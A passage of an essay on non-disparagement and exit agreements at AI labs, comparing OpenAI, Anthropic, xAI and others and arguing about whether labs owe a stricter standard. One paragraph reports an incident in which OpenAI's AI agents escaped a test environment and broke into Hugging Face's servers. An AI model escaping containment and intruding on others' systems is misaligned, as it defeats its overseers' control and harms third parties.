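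Secrecy probably did more damage at OpenAI than it would in a large layoff. When Meta offers the same form to 7,511 people in six months, people in the industry can guess that it exists. People who resign from a smaller company tend to leave one at a time, and each may assume that the others left on friendly terms with nothing critical to say. Current employees at OpenAI also had less reason to look at the clause in their joining papers, since they hadn't heard of anyone being affected by it.

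The seven-day deadline was much shorter than the federal minimum for releasing age-discrimination claims, but it was harsh mainly because of what people stood to lose if they missed it.

The real difference is in the first three rows. An engineer who resigns normally signs nothing new, so they can criticise the company using public information. OpenAI took that freedom away from people who had not asked the company for anything. Valley Radiology also asked someone who had resigned to sign, but it offered to waive repayment of her signing bonus in return. The consideration named in OpenAI's agreement was equity that had already vested.

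OpenAI could argue that the equity was conditional from the start, since the joining papers mentioned the release. That argument is fair for a release of claims but much weaker for the non-disparagement clause, because people would not expect a "general release" to contain one. If OpenAI could write whatever it liked into the release, it could have demanded almost anything in exchange for pay that people thought they had earned.

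Tying equity to the agreement also meant that OpenAI could have kept a critic out of the next share sale and left her to sue, rather than having to sue her and prove its loss.

### "That's normal"

Some people's first reaction to Piper's story was that OpenAI's agreement was normal because technology companies often ask departing staff not to disparage them.

Non-disparagement clauses are common, at least in severance agreements, and the wording of OpenAI's clause was no harsher than Meta's. But practitioners who call the clause standard are describing contracts that people sign in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI asked people who resigned to sign or risk losing what they already owned, so the practitioners' experience doesn't show that its agreement was standard.

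Piper denied that the policy was normal and said that the other leading AI labs had nothing similar. In her first article, she wrote that non-disclosure agreements were not unusual in Silicon Valley, but that putting vested equity at risk was unusual. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Bloomberg also called non-disclosure agreements standard, but reported that some OpenAI employees "bristled" at the link between staying silent and keeping their shares. The report suggests that employees objected to that link, but it relied on one unnamed person, so it isn't strong evidence of how many objected.

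The strongest defense of OpenAI's exit terms is that equity in private companies was already insecure, as SpaceX's buyback terms and Skype's treatment of Yee Lee showed. On this view, employees who accept such equity accept that it depends partly on the company's good will. OpenAI at least said in its joining papers that employees would have to sign something when they left. OpenAI also says it never took anyone's units, whereas Skype left Lee with nothing.

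Skype and SpaceX also had power over vested equity, so it is an exaggeration to call vested shares untouchable. But neither company's known terms took equity from people for refusing to sign an exit agreement, and Lee could criticise Skype on his blog without making his position worse. SpaceX's broad discretion came closer to this, but one or two other companies with harsh share terms don't make the practice ordinary.

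The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Meta has defended its agreement with Wynn-Williams by saying she signed it voluntarily. That defence has some force where a company pays a large sum it did not otherwise owe, although she disputes part of this. OpenAI would have had more trouble using it, because someone who signs to keep her own property has agreed to the contract but has hardly made a fair trade.

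### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic is a useful comparison because former OpenAI employees founded it and it also presents itself as concerned with safety. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that Anthropic had included "standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements", and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June.

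Anthropic's severance terms were close to the baseline. Companies typically offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so someone who resigned from Anthropic would probably not have been asked to sign, and one employee who left in mid-2023 said he had not been. Anyone who refused to sign would have lost the severance pay but kept their shares. A startup founder who defended Anthropic said an investor and a law firm had each given his company a severance template, and both templates contained a non-disparagement clause and a clause keeping the terms confidential. Two templates are a small sample, but Practical Law's California model also has both clauses.

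The employment contracts outside the United States departed further from the baseline. An employee who agrees to non-disparagement on joining is bound by it even if she later turns down severance, so she doesn't have the choice that makes the ordinary arrangement defensible. McCandlish did not say how many people had signed such contracts.

Anthropic's secrecy was also at the strict end. McCandlish first wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Critics called this untrue, and a former employee replied that the agreement they had signed explicitly forbade discussing its existence or terms. McCandlish then said the company was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone was now free to say they had signed one. Anthropic released that former employee from the agreement entirely.

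Anthropic's promise to other people who had already signed was in one respect narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI released most former staff from the non-disparagement clause, while Anthropic said it would not enforce its clause against anyone raising safety concerns. That promise might not protect a former engineer who criticised the company's managers. Both companies said they would keep honouring mutual agreements.

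Critics also asked why Anthropic had waited until July to speak, when it had started changing its forms two weeks after Piper's first article. It may have needed time to review the forms, or may have hoped nobody would ask. Either way, the timing suggests the OpenAI story led at least one other lab to reconsider a clause that most technology companies still treat as routine.

### Other labs, and the dismissals of 2026

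No exit agreement from xAI, Musk's AI company, appears to be public. The nearest evidence is a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI dismissed in September 2025. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that his supervisor fired him for raising safety concerns, and partly to stop his equity from vesting. If true, this would be a serious abuse, but it would differ from OpenAI's because Kim had not yet earned the equity. The complaint doesn't mention a severance offer. Kim probably did not sign a release of claims, because a release would normally have covered the claims in this lawsuit.

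Two years before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the labour board's prosecutors accused SpaceX of making severance depend on unlawful promises of silence. According to Morris (2024), they also objected that the agreements forced people into arbitration and kept them out of class actions. xAI's terms are not public, so we don't know whether it now uses the same form. Google DeepMind's terms are also not public, but one person who had worked at both OpenAI and Alphabet reported signing no non-disparagement agreement, only a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet.

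Outsiders know somewhat more about the labs' whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can raise concerns inside the company. In the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (November 2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public, though Anthropic planned to publish more. A good whistleblowing policy helps current employees, but it doesn't determine whether former employees may criticise the company in public.

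That question came up again in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

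The three gave a different account. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes a four-page letter they published on 8 October, in which they said the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of using access she had been given for recruiting to read an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access and it had not done so.

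Neither report mentions severance pay, a non-disparagement clause or any threat to the three researchers' equity. The researchers criticised OpenAI within about a week of the news of their dismissal. That is consistent with OpenAI having kept its 2024 promise, but also with the researchers having refused an agreement or OpenAI having offered them nothing. It is also not public whether OpenAI still has the power, written into its 2023 documents, to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

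Their case also shows how much power a lab keeps without a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI says the three mishandled information, which would breach the confidentiality agreement that employees sign on joining almost any technology company. That would be an ordinary reason to dismiss them. But if the three are right, OpenAI used a confidentiality rule to punish them for working with an outside evaluator, and removing the non-disparagement clause could not have prevented that.

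### Should AI labs meet a stricter standard?

McCandlish said that even routine non-disparagement clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission. Anthropic was therefore holding itself to a higher standard than the industry norm, and other AI labs have good reasons to do the same.

One difference is the size of the possible harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, a former employee's silence about an unpleasant team cost job seekers $100,000. If a lab is careless with a system that could help someone build a weapon, it may put millions of people at risk, and an engineer's severance pay doesn't account for the harm her silence does to them.

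Much of what a departing lab employee knows may also concern conduct that is risky but legal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. The letter called for a "right to warn". Bullock and Arnold (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, quote its complaint that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient", since these mainly cover illegal conduct. Governments have since added protections for AI workers, including in California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, so the gap has narrowed. But The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. A lab that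 lobbied against such laws can't credibly argue that whistleblower law makes it unnecessary for its former staff to speak publicly.

Some former employees also go on to evaluate the labs they left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed people from OpenAI who had moved to government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators, and asked how the public could trust an assessment by someone who might have promised not to criticise the company. Hilton argued that this overstated the problem, because people in such jobs already avoid disparaging companies so as not to seem partisan, and several had to give up their equity anyway. He may be right that few assessments would have been different without such a promise, but readers couldn't tell which ones because the evaluators couldn't disclose it.

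The main argument against a stricter standard is that it would change less than its supporters hope. Barnes, who had signed OpenAI's agreement, said that fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power over people's careers discouraged criticism much more.

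This is probably true of the most important warnings, because they tend to depend on confidential information. But it is a weak reason to keep the clause. If the clause has little effect on what people say, labs would lose little by dropping it. Criticism based on public facts can also be useful. A former employee who says that a lab's published safety report leaves out the hardest tests may reveal no secrets, but her experience helps readers see what is missing. Bullock and Arnold note that OpenAI's terms would have covered this sort of criticism.

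Labs can also argue that they are more exposed to unfair attacks than most companies. Rivals compete for the same few researchers, journalists follow departures closely, and a former employee with a grudge could present a personal quarrel as a safety warning. The lab might be unable to reply without revealing confidential details about the employee or its models. This is a good reason to want some protection. But other former employees are often best placed to spot a false warning, and the same clause would bar them from criticising the company on a different point in their reply.

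A standard based on a lab's mission would also be strictest for companies that promise to be careful, while letting a reckless competitor keep its former staff quiet. Some labs might respond by promising less. A lab's stated mission does make silence look worse, as it did for OpenAI, which had told the public that no one person should be trusted with its technology. But the danger of what a company is building is a stronger reason for a stricter standard, and it applies equally to a lab that has never mentioned safety.

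Labs could therefore reasonably keep strict confidentiality agreements, since model weights and methods for making weapons should stay secret, while leaving non-disparagement clauses out of their standard severance forms. Individual settlements are harder, because after months of accusations a lab and a former employee might both want to stop attacking each other. Banning all non-disparagement promises could leave them able to resolve the dispute only in court. But if the former employee later took a job evaluating that lab's models, the people relying on her work would need to know what she had promised, so the settlement should at least allow her to tell them.
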